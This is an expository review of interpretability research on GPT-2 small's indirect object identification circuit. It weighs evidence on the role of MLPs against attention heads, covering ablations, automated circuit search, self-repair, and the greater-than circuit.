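A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much the circuit depends on the MLPs between its heads. Variengien, the paper's second author, tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value from a different sentence. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when all MLPs were allowed on its paths, but 22% when only direct connections between heads were allowed inside it. The second run also let more heads and MLPs feed into the early parts of the circuit, which should, if anything, have raised the score, so the drop is stronger evidence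 that the MLPs matter. However, the two runs are not a clean comparison, and the results varied enormously from sentence to sentence.

Even the 50% is well below the original 87%. Variengien attributed the gap to a harsher kind of ablation and to the stricter requirement that information travel along the right paths. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as the faithfulness score had suggested, though the result was not low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

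### Knocking out the MLPs

Wang and colleagues did run some experiments on MLPs, reported in Appendix J. They knocked out each MLP in turn and used path patching to measure each one's direct effect on the logits.

| MLPs knocked out | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Logit difference of 3.56 |
| MLP0 | Logit difference changes sign |
| Any other single MLP | Little effect |
| All except MLP0 | Logit difference of −1.1 |

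Without MLP0, the model on average preferred "John" to "Mary". No other MLP seemed to matter much by itself, but knocking out the other 11 together was about as damaging as knocking out MLP0. A search that tested MLPs one at a time would therefore have kept MLP0 and discarded the other 11, even though the model can't do the task without them.

Components can matter so little singly and so much together for at least two reasons. They may stand in for one another, as the backup name movers do for the regular ones, or each may make a small contribution that the model can do without. Wang and colleagues had just seen the first case in the attention heads, where knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They searched for the substitute heads and added eight of them to the circuit. They didn't do the same for the MLPs, and left "a more precise investigation" to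 future work.

Knocking out 11 layers at once is a coarse test, however. Mean ablation mostly removed information that varies between sentences from the same template, such as which names appear and whether one is repeated. This suggests that later components use information about the names from the MLPs' outputs. But the MLPs might only be converting each name into a form that the heads can use, which would be a much smaller role than comparing names or choosing between them. The experiment can't distinguish between these roles, so later studies had to work out what the MLPs contribute.

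### The scope of the explanation

The appendix also justifies the focus on heads on the grounds that they are "the only modules in transformers that move information across token positions". This applies the routing view to a task that seems to consist of routing. Miller and colleagues summarise the reasoning more strongly, saying that IOI should need only attention because the task only involves moving information between tokens.

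Some head has to carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but other steps may not need one. The first step of the algorithm is to identify the names. Whether a word is a name depends mostly on the word itself, so an MLP could identify names without information from other positions. None of the seven classes of heads performs this step. The duplicate token heads respond to repeated tokens in general, including random ones, not just to names.

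Two features of the method would have hidden a component that recognises names. First, Wang and colleagues traced the inputs to the name movers' queries but not to their keys and values, where information about "Mary" enters. They reasoned that the values appeared to be copies of the input tokens and that the keys probably contained little that was specific to the task. Second, their reference sentences have names in the same places as the originals, so mean ablation preserves the information that a word is a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for anyone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all.

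A transformer may well be able to do the core of the task without MLPs. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a drastically simplified version of the task in models with only attention layers. This helps show what the task requires, but GPT-2 small has MLPs and fails without them.

Wang and colleagues were open about the omission. They state it in the section on how they found the circuit, where they also report the damaging result from Appendix J, and they list the effect of MLPs among the things they do not understand. This choice of scope is hard to fault, especially in the first study of its kind. They also describe the work as the largest end-to-end attempt at reverse engineering a natural behaviour in a language model, and at one point say they have provided an end-to-end explanation of the high logit difference.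 A review posted under *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* quotes the conference's programme chairs asking for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated claims.

The explanation is "end-to-end" in the sense that the chain of heads reaches from the names in the prompt to the prediction. It doesn't cover everything the model needs to get the answer, though, because it gives no role to the MLPs, which the paper's own knockouts show are necessary. The heads' attention patterns, the patched position signals and the adversarial sentences still support the account of how information about the repeated name reaches the name movers.

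### How later studies used the list of heads

Later researchers often adopted the circuit along with its focus on attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) follows the original path patching procedure as closely as possible in GPT-2 medium and reports the same circuit, again made up of heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracks the circuit through training by measuring what share of all heads' total direct effect comes from the name movers and related heads. That total excludes MLPs, so the measure would not change if they contributed more.

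In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) wanted a list of correct connections against which to check ACDC, their automated search method. MLPs are nodes in their graph of the model, so the list had to account for the MLPs' connections. They included every connection between the MLPs and the circuit's heads, as well as the MLPs' connections to the input and output. The resulting circuit had 1,041 of the model's roughly 33,000 connections. On 50 sentences from one template, it had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The benchmark thus counts the MLP connections as correct by default, although nobody had tested them individually.

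IOI has since become the most replicated task in circuit-finding research, according to *CircuitKIT*. That toolkit runs six search algorithms on GPT-2 small and measures how far their top-scoring heads overlap with Wang and colleagues' classes, so an algorithm gets no credit for finding an important MLP. The original study's focus on attention heads has also come to be read as a finding about the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, which wrongly attributes the work to Anthropic and says that MLPs play "a relatively minor role" compared with the heads. Wang and colleagues had reported that knocking out either MLP0 or all the other MLPs makes the model prefer the wrong name.

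## What the MLPs do in indirect object identification

The named parts of the circuit that Wang and colleagues published were all heads, which seemed natural at the time because the task mainly requires moving a name from one place to another. Newcomers were then advised to expect MLPs to matter in tasks that need nonlinear reasoning, and not to dwell on MLP0. Ablating MLP0 ruins GPT-2 small's performance in general, so the damage is weak evidence about its role in any one task.

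The paper's own knockouts had nevertheless shown that the model prefers the wrong name without MLP0, and also without the other 11 MLPs. Two guesses about the reason date from soon after publication:

- **Extended embedding:** MLP0 finishes the job of the token embedding, by turning each token into the form that later layers read.
- **Generic processing:** the later MLPs boost or suppress certain directions in the residual stream, in a way that has nothing to do with IOI in particular.

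If both are right, leaving out the MLPs did little harm to the explanation, because they are part of the background processing that every task needs. An early observation suggests that this isn't true of all models. GPT-Neo, an EleutherAI model about the same size as GPT-2 small, seemed to do IOI by composing MLPs, with later ones building on the output of earlier ones. No worked-out circuit supported the observation, but if it is correct, two similar models divide the same task differently between heads and MLPs.

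### MLP0 as part of the embedding

The extended embedding guess starts from a peculiarity of GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. Leaving aside normalisation, suppose the embedding $e_a$ of token $a$ passed through the model unchanged. The logit of token $b$ would then be

$$\text{logit}_b = e_b \cdot e_a$$

This dot product is usually largest when $b = a$, because it then equals the vector's squared length. The model would therefore predict the token it had just read, which is rarely the right continuation. It has to convert its input into something else early on, and MLP0 is the first MLP that could do this.

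If the guess is right, MLP0's output should depend mainly on the token at its own position, although the heads of layer 0 run first and could bring in information about earlier tokens. Replacing its output at "John" with the average of its outputs at "John" over many sentences should therefore leave the model's answer intact. This would be a more precise test than the original knockout, which erased the name itself and so couldn't distinguish re-encoding names from comparing them.

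Two of the three duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are in layer 0 and run before MLP0, so they must detect the repeated name from the raw embeddings. The other 24 heads of the circuit come later and can read names after MLP0 has processed them. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues' copying test showed that name movers can copy a name from the residual stream after MLP0.

Ablation is weak evidence about early layers, however, because they tend to matter for every task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared ablating heads selected for a task with ablating random heads from the same layers. In OLMo 1B, the heads selected for continuing sequences such as the days of the week were in layer 0. Ablating them cut accuracy by 81 percentage points, but ablating random heads from layer 0 cut it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage had little to do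 with the selection. MLP0 has no such control, because each layer has only one MLP. To find out whether MLP0 does anything specific to IOI, one has to compare tasks or study its components separately.

### What automated searches find

Conmy and colleagues' search method, ACDC, could in principle have shown which MLPs belong in the circuit, because its candidates include MLPs. It starts from the full graph of connections between components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a sentence with three different names and measures the KL divergence, or how far the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, the search permanently deletes the connection.

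With a threshold of 0.0575, the search took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine were sufficient to complete the task. With a lower threshold of 0.00398, the search kept 443 of 32,923 connections, including some of the negative name movers' connections and some from heads outside the original circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

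This is good evidence that the main heads matter even when MLPs are also candidates for the circuit. It is less informative about the MLPs, because their importance in the original knockouts appeared only when 11 of them were removed together. ACDC partly accounts for this by testing each connection with all the earlier deletions still in place. But it applies its threshold to the rise in divergence at each step, not to the total. Eleven connections that each raised the divergence by 0.05 would all fall below the threshold of 0.0575, yet deleting them would raise it by 0.55 in total. That is more than the divergence of 0.44 between the full model and the reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues built from Wang and colleagues' results.

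ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When it optimised the logit difference, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. An MLP that suppressed the right name would be just as easy to miss, and the generic processing guess predicts some suppression.

The search is also sensitive to its settings. Conmy and colleagues measured how well it separated connections in the reference circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance.

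| What the search tries to preserve | Replacement for a deleted connection | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Value from a three-name sentence | 0.869 |
| Logit difference | Value from a three-name sentence | 0.589 |
| Output probabilities | Zero | 0.539 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 |

Even the best of these scores can't confirm the role of any particular MLP, because the reference circuit includes the MLPs' connections by default. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and lack some important ones.

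Some later methods have avoided the problem by returning to heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a method whose final output for IOI is a set of attention heads, so the result can be compared with the known circuit. This is a sensible way to test a new method, but it also means that the 2022 list of heads determines what the method can find.

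The circuit's size depends on how much of the model's performance it must reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) ranks connections with a faster, gradient-based method and adds them in order of importance until the circuit reaches a performance target on IOI. The experiment used two versions of a model, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to cause errors.

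| Faithfulness target | Connections needed, standard | Connections needed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the standard model, going from 85% to 95% takes 16 times as many connections. The difference between a fairly good circuit and a very good one therefore comes from many small contributions. The 11 later MLPs in GPT-2 small seem to make contributions of this kind, since each matters little alone. If so, whether they count as part of the circuit depends largely on the target a researcher sets.

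### Why faithfulness scores don't settle it

The faithfulness score for the original circuit is a poor measure of how much the head-only explanation leaves out, because it changes a great deal for reasons unrelated to MLPs. Miller and colleagues found that the score fell when they ablated components at every token position, instead of sparing the positions where a head is active in the circuit. It rose steadily as they averaged over more reference sentences, of which Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template.

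The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the two sentences' ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. On the real data, taking percentages first also gave substantially higher scores. The setting with a median well above 100% was the one that best matched the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it, with connections ablated at specific positions.

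Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case where a knockout improves the circuit. They used sentences in which an extra mention of Mary makes both names appear twice, like the adversarial sentences Wang and colleagues had tried on the full model. They also tried a version with a third "Mary".

| Sentence type | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
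|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit outperforms the model because the test ablates the competing route from the second "Mary". In the intact model, duplicate token heads receive information about both repeated names, and some S-inhibition heads divide their attention between them. The original circuit includes only the route from the second "John", which leaves the S-inhibition heads with the right name to suppress. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject.

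When Nainani and colleagues searched again on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The enlarged circuits reached faithfulness scores of about 77% and 78%. This suggests the heads have fairly stable roles. But the researchers followed the original search procedure, which covers only heads, so finding the same heads again is not evidence that MLPs are uninvolved.

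### Suppression and self-repair

The best evidence that late MLPs do generic suppression comes from a different task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. For each layer they measured two effects on the logit of the model's top prediction:

- the direct effect, which they read off with the logit lens
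- the total effect, which is the change in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because removing a layer also disrupts the layers that rely on it. The result held when attention and MLP layers were compared together, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers.

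Changes in later layers explained the gap. After McGrath and colleagues ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLPs had also been lowering the logit of the leading token, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

This looks like repair. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the right token's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. Without the attention layer, the MLP has less to suppress and subtracts only 0.2. The total falls by 2.2, to −0.2, although the attention layer was contributing 3. An ablation experiment will therefore understate what the attention layer did, even though the MLP is only subtracting less and hasn't taken over the layer's work.

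Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this effect in ordinary text, and in several families of models. They ablated one head at a time and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was contributing 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found it in many late heads, but it was partial and very uneven. On some tokens, the later components overcompensated and the model did better without the head.

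Rushing and Nanda trace the MLPs' part in this to a small number of "erasure" neurons, but which neurons do the erasing varies from prompt to prompt. The suppression is therefore generic for a layer as a whole, since it occurs on all kinds of text, but not for individual neurons. A late MLP could do the same general job on IOI as elsewhere and still use neurons that respond to names. The guess that the MLPs do generic processing would then be true in a weaker sense than its wording suggests.

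Part of the repair involves neither heads nor MLPs. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

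Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. With a logit of 15 and a scale ratio of 1.02, the first term adds 0.3, which can offset much of the loss of one head. The effect should matter less for IOI, where researchers usually measure the difference between two logits. The same formula applies to the difference, so for a difference of 3.56 the first term adds only 0.07.

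These findings complicate the account of the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues looked only at other heads to find what compensated for knocking out the name movers. At least two MLPs come after each name mover. If these MLPs normally suppress the name that the name movers promote, they would suppress it less after the knockout, which would account for some of the recovery. Wang and colleagues did see other heads contribute more, so heads clearly did part of the compensating, but how much the MLPs did is unknown.

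Compensation of this kind could also explain why no single MLP after MLP0 seemed to matter much. If these MLPs only amplified the model's existing preference for "Mary", removing them would weaken that preference without reversing it. Knocking out all 11 did reverse it, so some of them must do more than amplify. They might, for example, supply information that the heads between them need.

Research on self-repair in IOI still concentrates on heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding components that take over when others fail, and tests it on 96 IOI sentences. The method's score depends on how highly it ranks the eight documented backup heads compared with other heads, so finding an MLP that helped restore the answer could not improve the score.

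### MLPs that unrelated tasks share

One direct test of whether MLPs do generic work is whether the same ones appear in circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a question about copying colours, and two sets of school science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. The model has 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads, so the shared set included half of its MLPs but fewer than one in 200 of its heads.

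The shared components are also important. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks in five models and found that, for every task except addition, ablating the components shared by both circuits did more damage than ablating those unique to one. The components unique to IOI mattered little even for IOI. These results are what we would expect if the generic processing guess is right.

But the size of the blocks could produce the same pattern. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. If addition used one set and IOI another, the block would still appear in both circuits. Li and Subramani's neuron-level results suggest that this is common. When circuits were made of whole blocks and heads, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits, depending on how components were scored. When circuits were made of neurons,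 the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. So for most tasks, an MLP block that looks generic contains neurons that are quite specific to the task.

IOI is the exception, since ablating its neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. This may mean that MLPs do nothing specific for the task, which would support both the generic processing guess and the original focus on heads. But the neuron-level circuits included only neurons that were important on at least half of a task's prompts. Names vary between IOI prompts, so a neuron that responds to "Mary" or to a small group of names would rarely qualify. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed set of IOI neurons, but it doesn't rule out neurons that handle particular names.

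The figure of 14 out of 17 also comes from only one of the two scoring methods. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits that the method behind the 14 MLPs found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. So the method affected the circuit more than the task did.

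Li and Subramani examined the three shared heads but left the 14 MLPs for future work. One head attends 7.9 times more to the start of the text than to the rest of the prompt. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. So the shared heads seem to be general-purpose too. Being generic isn't a good reason to leave a component out of an explanation, and Wang and colleagues included induction heads and previous-token heads in their circuit although both serve many other purposes.

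### Solving the task without MLPs

The strongest support for an account based on heads is a model that has nothing else. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of IOI. The vocabulary consists of six names and two markers. Each sequence has a start marker, three names, a second marker and the answer, in one of two patterns:

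- John, Mary, Mary → John
- John, Mary, John → Mary

With one layer, two heads, no MLPs and no normalisation, the model gets every sequence right. A model with a single head gives each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%.

The two heads of the successful model divide the work by a kind of arithmetic. Take the second pattern, where the answer is "Mary". At the last marker, one head attends about equally to the first two names and copies both. The other attends to the repeated "John" and to "Mary", and writes roughly the difference between them. Writing $e$ for the direction of each name, the sum is

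$$(e_{\text{Mary}} + e_{\text{John}}) + (e_{\text{Mary}} - e_{\text{John}}) = 2\,e_{\text{Mary}}$$

"John" cancels out and "Mary" remains. The measured outputs match this only approximately, because the second head's output also has a component along the sum of the two names. Both heads rely on word order. When Adhikari trained the same model without position information, its accuracy was about 70%.

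A model with two layers of one head each learns a different solution. Its first head gathers information at the repeated name, and that information determines which positions the second head attends to and what it copies. Removing the first head's contribution to the second head's queries eliminated the model's accuracy, and removing its contribution to the values cut accuracy by 93%. This solution is closer to that of GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads influence the name movers' attention through the name movers' queries.

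Adhikari's models show that picking out the unrepeated name doesn't require an MLP. Attention can compare tokens, and adding and subtracting copies of names is enough to choose between the names. This confirms the intuition behind the original focus on heads, at least for the symbolic task. But the models trained on all 60 possible sequences, so their perfect accuracy doesn't show that they would handle unseen names or patterns.

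GPT-2 small may work differently. Adhikari's models had no MLPs, whereas GPT-2 small has 12 and learned to predict all kinds of text, with nothing in its training to stop it from using them for IOI. The symbolic task's vocabulary also contains only names, so the model never has to recognise a name or decide what kind of word comes next, which are the steps where MLPs seem most likely to help. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than necessary because the models have to learn many tasks at once. If so, GPT-2 small could well use MLPs for something that a specialised model does without them.

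### Failures that the usual measure hides

In GPT-2 small, words other than names can determine whether the model succeeds at the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave the model 300 IOI sentences, each with one of eight objects, such as a drink, a book or the keys. The model answered 79.7% correctly. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

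To look for a cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The feature most strongly associated with failure had an automatic label about cryptographic keys, which suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was interfering with the task. But when they removed the feature from the residual stream, accuracy on the sentences about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In each of five repetitions with newly generated sentences, the model failed on most of the sentences about keys, but this feature had the strongest association with failure in only one.

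The audit can't attribute the failures to heads or MLPs, because it examined the residual stream at the start of layer 8, which contains the output of both. Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any word other than the right name as a failure. The results may differ because the model often continues "gave the keys to" with a word like "the" instead of a name. The standard measure, logit difference, would not detect this because it compares only the two names.

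Something similar happens in OLMoE, one of the models in Xu's study. It ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of sentences but produces the right name on only 58.6%, because other words or punctuation often score higher than both names. If MLPs help the model predict that a name comes next, a study based on the logit difference would miss most of that contribution.

### Searches over heads in 2026

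Xu tested whether Wang and colleagues' types of heads carry over to newer models. The study covers 500 IOI sentences and three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns. For example, a candidate name mover attends from the last token more to the indirect object than to the subject. Xu then ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

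| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. In Pythia, ablating the apparent name movers improves accuracy, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model prefers the wrong name. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads hardly changes accuracy but reduces the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. An attention pattern that matches a head's expected role is therefore not enough to show what the head contributes, or that the same circuit exists in another model.

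Xu also reports that "GPT-2 124M" can't do the task, with 13% accuracy. This is probably not the GPT-2 small that other studies found could do it. Xu's companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lists GPT-2 124M as a model with the same architecture, trained on the web dataset FineWeb. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* applies the same method to simple copying and finds a small group of induction heads that matters in every model tested. Unlike IOI, copying a repeated sequence seems to work in much the same way across models.

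OLMo and OLMoE use different heads for IOI, although they have similar architectures and were trained on related data. They differ mainly in their MLPs. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with 64 smaller ones and uses eight of them for each token. Based on three other tasks, Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models tend to build on previous-token heads, with IOI as an exception. The study includes only one such model, so other differences in training could be responsible.

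Because the study ablates only heads, it can't show what the experts do or why the heads would adapt to them. The same applies to GPT-Neo, where the MLPs may perform much of the computation themselves. Running one search over heads and MLPs in both GPT-Neo and GPT-2 small would show whether the head-only circuit reflects the task or a particular model's way of doing it.

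## The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already searched jointly over heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, they studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Variengien had also worked on the IOI circuit, which came out six months earlier, and both studies used the same model and the same main technique, path patching. They could find different components because Wang and colleagues had treated MLPs as connections between heads, while Hanna and colleagues made all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs candidates for the circuit. Hanna and colleagues concluded that heads retrieve the start year and MLPs compare it with the possible end years.

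### The task and the "01" prompts

Hanna and colleagues generated their prompts from one template, "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". They used 120 nouns, such as "war", "siege" and "pilgrimage", centuries from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98. GPT-2 splits most of these years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but some frequent years, such as 1700, are a single token. The researchers left such years out because the token "17" would never be followed by "00" in ordinary text.

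Their main score is the probability that the model gives to valid end years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

Here $YY$ is the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit ending $y$. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on 10,000 prompts, and its top answer was always valid.

A model that ignored the prompt and always answered "99" would get a perfect score on this measure. The paper therefore adds a second measure, cutoff sharpness, defined as $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$. For a start year of 32, this is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31. GPT-2 small scored 6.0%, which is low partly because the model spreads its probability over many valid years. It favours the first 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because few wars or pilgrimages in its training data lasted longer.

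For patching, they replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Nearly every ending is valid on this prompt. If a component normally raises the probability of years after 32, patching in its value from the 01 prompt will make it raise the probability of years after 01, including many wrong answers, and the score will fall.

Both prompts call for a two-digit number, so the search won't find the components that make the model answer with one. Similarly, the reference sentences kept the IOI analysis from finding any components that recognise names.

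### Tracing the circuit

A search for the circuit should include every head and MLP, because there is no reason to rule out either kind of component beforehand. The residual stream at the last position is the sum of the token embedding there and the outputs of the heads and MLPs. The last token is "17", so its embedding contains nothing about the start year. Any information about the start year that reaches the logits must therefore come from one of the 144 heads or 12 MLPs. However, Hanna and colleagues patched these components one at a time, so they could still have missed one if another component can make up for its loss.

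They worked backwards from the output:

1. Patching each component's direct path to the logits showed that MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 mattered most, together with head 9.1.
2. An MLP at the last position can't read the start year from an earlier one, so they looked for what fed these four. MLP 11 depended mostly on MLPs 8 to 10, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
3. MLP 8 also depended on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

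Later papers usually list eight heads, adding 6.1 to these seven.

The heads attend from the last position to the start year. According to the logit lens, their outputs raise the start year's logit more than any other token's. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the IOI circuit, and at the second "17" an induction head should copy the "32" that followed the first. But the score counts 32 as a wrong answer, so copying alone can't explain the model's success.

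The outputs of the late MLPs look quite different. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP 11 does the same, but mainly for the first 50 or so of those years, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8's output shows a pattern centred on the start year, with no sign of a greater-than comparison.

To find out how MLP 8 contributes, Hanna and colleagues patched its direct path to the logits and its paths through later MLPs separately. They did the same for the others:

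| MLP | Fall in performance, direct path patched | Fall in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through the later MLPs, MLP 10 mainly affects them directly, and MLP 9 does both about equally. MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only affect them directly. A study that relied on the logit lens alone would have underrated MLP 8. What MLP 8 computes for the later MLPs is still unclear.

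The final test was stricter about MLPs than the IOI test, in which all 12 MLPs kept running outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues used the normal prompt only along the paths in their circuit and the 01 prompt everywhere else. Even MLPs 8 to 11 received 01 values from any component outside the circuit.

| What receives the normal prompt | Probability difference |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 81.7% |
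| Only the circuit | 72.7% |
| Everything except the circuit | −36.6% |

The circuit keeps about 89% of the model's score. Without it, the model gives more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Those that shared no heads or no MLPs with the original did very badly. Among the rest, sharing MLPs with the original made the most difference.

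The early layers still ran normally in this test where they supplied the heads, so it gives little evidence about how the start year gets into a form the heads can copy. According to an appendix, most of this information comes through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, all acting at the start year's own position. Adding these components and restricting the heads' keys and values to them reduced the score only slightly, to 71.5%. The heads' queries still received normal input, so even this version of the circuit is not quite complete.

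The appendix also gives some support to the guess that MLP0 is an extension of the embedding. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP0 didn't depend on any of the layer 0 heads for this task, even though those heads run before it. MLP0 therefore seems to work mainly from the token itself, as an extension of the embedding would.

### Comparing numbers with many neurons

Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output direction, so its effect on the possible end years has a fixed shape. Leaving aside normalisation, the MLP's contribution to the logit of end year $y$ is

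$$\sum_n a_n(YY)\, w_n(y)$$

where $a_n(YY)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for start year $YY$, and $w_n(y)$ is how much its output direction raises or lowers $y$. A new start year changes the activation but not $w_n$. A single neuron can therefore make its effect stronger or weaker, but it can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57.

Several neurons together can. Take three invented neurons with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. Each one switches on once the start year reaches its threshold, and then lowers every end year up to that threshold by 1. For a start year of 40, the first two are on and the third is off:

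| End year | Neuron 20 | Neuron 40 | Neuron 60 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 to 20 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 21 to 40 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 41 to 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is lower for every year up to 40 than for any year after 40, so the cutoff is correct for a start year of 40. If the start year is 60 instead, the third neuron switches on and the cutoff moves to 60. For start years between 40 and 60, the comparison is only approximate. For a start year of 50, the same two neurons are on as for 40, so no neuron lowers the sum for the years from 41 to 50. Neurons with more closely spaced thresholds would make the comparison more accurate, and a neuron for every start year would make it exact.

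Hanna and colleagues patched each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons and found that most had almost no effect on the task. The fourth most important neuron raises later years whatever the start year is. The third does nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, and the tenth lowers every end year when the start year is in the last decade or so of the century. None of them computes greater-than alone, but the summed output of the top 10 roughly does, and the summed output of the top 100 or 200 consistently steps up between the start year and the year after. They report that the other MLPs divide the work among their neurons in a similar way.

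In principle, a head could make the comparison without any MLP. Once it attends to "32", its output map could turn that token into a vector that raises the logits of 33, 34 and so on, just as a head in a one-layer model can turn "keep" into "mind". Successor heads, which raise the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, do something similar. GPT-2 small instead makes the comparison in its MLPs, and only a search that included both heads and MLPs could have shown this.

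### What a head-only search would have found

If Hanna and colleagues had used the IOI method, which credits a head with whatever later MLPs do with its output, they would probably have found much the same heads. Attention patterns would have shown these heads reading the start year, and the logit lens would have shown them copying it. The circuit would have passed a faithfulness test because all the MLPs were left running, but it would not have included the step that compares the years.

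A missing MLP is harder to notice when the answer is already in the prompt. In IOI, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", which is the right answer, so the chain of heads seems complete. In the greater-than circuit, the heads raise the logit of 32, which is wrong, and another component has to convert this into higher logits for larger numbers. Someone would therefore probably have noticed a missing MLP here.

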